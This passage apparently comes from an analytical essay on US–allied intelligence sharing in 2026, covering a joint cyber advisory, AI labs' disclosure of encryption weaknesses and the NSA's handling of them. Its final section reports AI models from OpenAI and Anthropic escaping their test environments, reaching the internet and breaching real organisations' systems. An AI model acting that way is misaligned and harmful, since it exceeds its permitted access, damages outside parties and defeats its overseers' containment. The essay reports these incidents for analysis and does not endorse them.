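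Cybersecurity Dive lists the document's signatories as the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency for the United States, and the signals-intelligence agencies of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. So the people who signed for those four countries head the defensive arms of the same agencies that exchange intercepted messages with the NSA. The agencies were evidently still able to agree on a text while the four countries' prime ministers and the Commerce Department were at odds.

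Officials told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that the fast rise of Chinese and Japanese models helped explain the warning's urgency. Intelligence agencies had not expected them to come so close so soon. Alliance theory would expect a shared outside threat to hold partners together, and this one gave the four junior members a reason to set the ban aside. The German Marshall Fund thought trust between European and American cyber specialists had survived, thanks to years of joint operations and shared responses to state-backed attacks. It did not measure that trust, but its view agrees with research by Tuinier and colleagues on personal ties between services.

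The warning is still weak evidence of close cooperation, because signing a joint statement takes almost no commitment, and even partners that had begun to hold back intelligence could have signed this one. The agencies advised defenders to use AI against intruders while the ban kept Anthropic's best models from them, and offered no remedy. They also predicted that AI would uncover new zero-days, but did not promise to tell one another about any they found. It would be much stronger evidence if the leader shared a secret it could have kept, and one such secret came up in December.

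### What Washington told its allies about broken encryption

On 2 December the NSA and two other American cybersecurity bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, though, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. Quantum computers could break much of today's encryption, but they should not be able to quickly solve the mathematical problems that post-quantum encryption relies on.

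Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed three days later that the discoveries were theirs. Researchers at each company had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). The companies said that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, and that they had promptly reported them to the American government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected systems or say when they made the discoveries.

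The case is a good test of withholding because the United States had so much to gain from keeping the discovery secret. A secret way through encryption would let the NSA read more of what it intercepts, including messages it recorded years ago but could not read at the time. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery and said it would remain "the domain of national security". That may reassure bank customers, but national security agencies are the attackers that foreign ministries worry about.

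Whitehouse said on 3 December that the NCSC had heard of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Britain may have learned before the public did, but he did not say when the NCSC was told. He also declined to name the algorithms. He referred questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret to the NSA, as a partner does when another state controls the intelligence.

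| Government | What is public about when it learned | Public response |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The companies reported "promptly"; no date | Warning on 2 December |
| Britain | From its American partner, through classified channels; no date | Confirmed the discovery on 3 December |
| Germany | Nothing about any private notice | Urged a rapid switch on 3 December |
| France, the EU, Canada, Australia and New Zealand | Unclear | Unclear |

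Germany's public position changed quickly. In mid-November its cybersecurity agency, the BSI, still described current encryption as secure for now and expected the transition to quantum-safe encryption to last until 2035 (BSI, *Post-Quanten-Kryptografie*, 2026). It advised organisations to combine old and new methods in the meantime, so that breaking one would not expose the data. A day after the American warning, it recommended that companies and public bodies switch quickly and consistently (*BSI empfiehlt zügigen Umstieg auf quantensichere Kryptografie*, 2026). The NSA had already made a similar call, according to Teraz.sk's *BSI vyzval na posilnenie šifrovania údajov pre obavy z vývoja AI* (2026).

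The sequence fits either a government that learned from the NSA's press release or one that knew earlier but could not say so, because a public report in November that suddenly doubted current encryption would have revealed the secret. If Britain knew first, the third-party rule would have barred it from privately warning Berlin without American consent. Two allies running much of the same encryption could therefore have had quite different amounts of time to prepare.

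Washington may have had weeks to decide whom to tell. *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk* (Alspach, 2026) cites a Reuters source who said that Anthropic's cryptography research had been in a "holding pattern" since October and that Google had largely halted its own in November. OpenAI reportedly stopped work on possible breakthroughs at the NSA's request. If the pauses followed the discoveries, the American government knew for a month or two before it warned the public. This is a guess, because the companies have not given dates.

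The US government withheld information in this case, but only to a mild degree. It announced that a problem existed and told at least one partner more than it told the public, but kept the details back. For defence, the missing details matter less than they would with a software flaw, because post-quantum encryption already exists and a ministry can adopt it without knowing what was wrong with the old kind. The details matter more for past messages, because a government that doesn't know which method failed can't work out which of its old messages someone may now be able to read, or warn the people named in them.

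The disclosure is also weak evidence of American goodwill, because an agency that cared only about American security would probably have done much the same. Silence would have been risky. Two companies had found weaknesses separately, so a rival state might soon find them too. According to an Axios report that Alspach cites, officials worried that China could steal the research. American networks use the same encryption as everyone else's, and the NSA could not have moved its own contractors to something better without outsiders noticing.

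Timetables for switching to post-quantum encryption now differ widely. Anthropic and OpenAI, who know exactly what they found, have moved their own switch up from several years away to the first half of 2027. Britain still plans to move its highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, though Whitehouse insisted that the deadlines were not optional. He also said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 percent of British internet traffic. The gap is consistent with the NSA having told London less than the companies know, but it does not prove this, because a state has far more old equipment to replace than a young company.

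Later discoveries may reach allies more slowly. According to Alspach, Reuters reported on 6 December that the NSA was considering whether to require companies to submit significant findings from AI-assisted cryptography research to the agency first. It was also considering security clearances for specialists doing sensitive work and limits on commercial users' ability to find cryptographic weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI have already begun tightening safeguards so that their models do not help develop new attacks on widely used encryption. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

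If the NSA adopts the first of these rules, its officials would see every major weakness that American AI companies find before any ally could, and would decide who heard about it next. An allied researcher with an ordinary subscription might be unable to look for the same weakness. The rule could also conflict with the flaw-reporting condition in the Commission's draft cloud law, which now mainly affects Chinese companies. Whether American companies would also fail that condition depends on the final texts and on whether a weakness in mathematics counts as a flaw.

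### No public case of AI hacking between allies

Nobody has published evidence that any state used AI to break into an ally's computers in 2026. The NSA reportedly used Mythos, but no report names a target. Two of the five strains, the targeting of allies and unannounced operations through their networks, therefore remain predictions.

The absence of reported intrusions offers little reassurance. Mythos Preview was only eight months old in December, while GCHQ's software went unnoticed inside Belgacom for about two years. Allies that did find an intruder would have reasons to keep quiet, as Belgium's ministers did. The events of 2026 can't show whether AI changed how much the leading country spied on its allies.

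AI models broke into real organisations in 2026, but this happened by accident during company tests, and no government ordered it. DW reported that two OpenAI models escaped their test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then checked its records and found three cases in which a Claude model had left its test environment and breached an organisation's systems.

Such accidents still complicate relations between allies. Suppose a security team in Ottawa finds an American-made AI agent moving through a ministry's network. The agent may belong to the NSA, to a criminal who has tricked a commercial model into helping, or to a company whose test has gone wrong. The Canadian government could ask Washington, but Washington would have reason to deny that the agent was the NSA's whether or not it was. The Belgacom investigators could match code names to Snowden's files,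 but the traces of a model available to thousands of customers may not reveal who used it.
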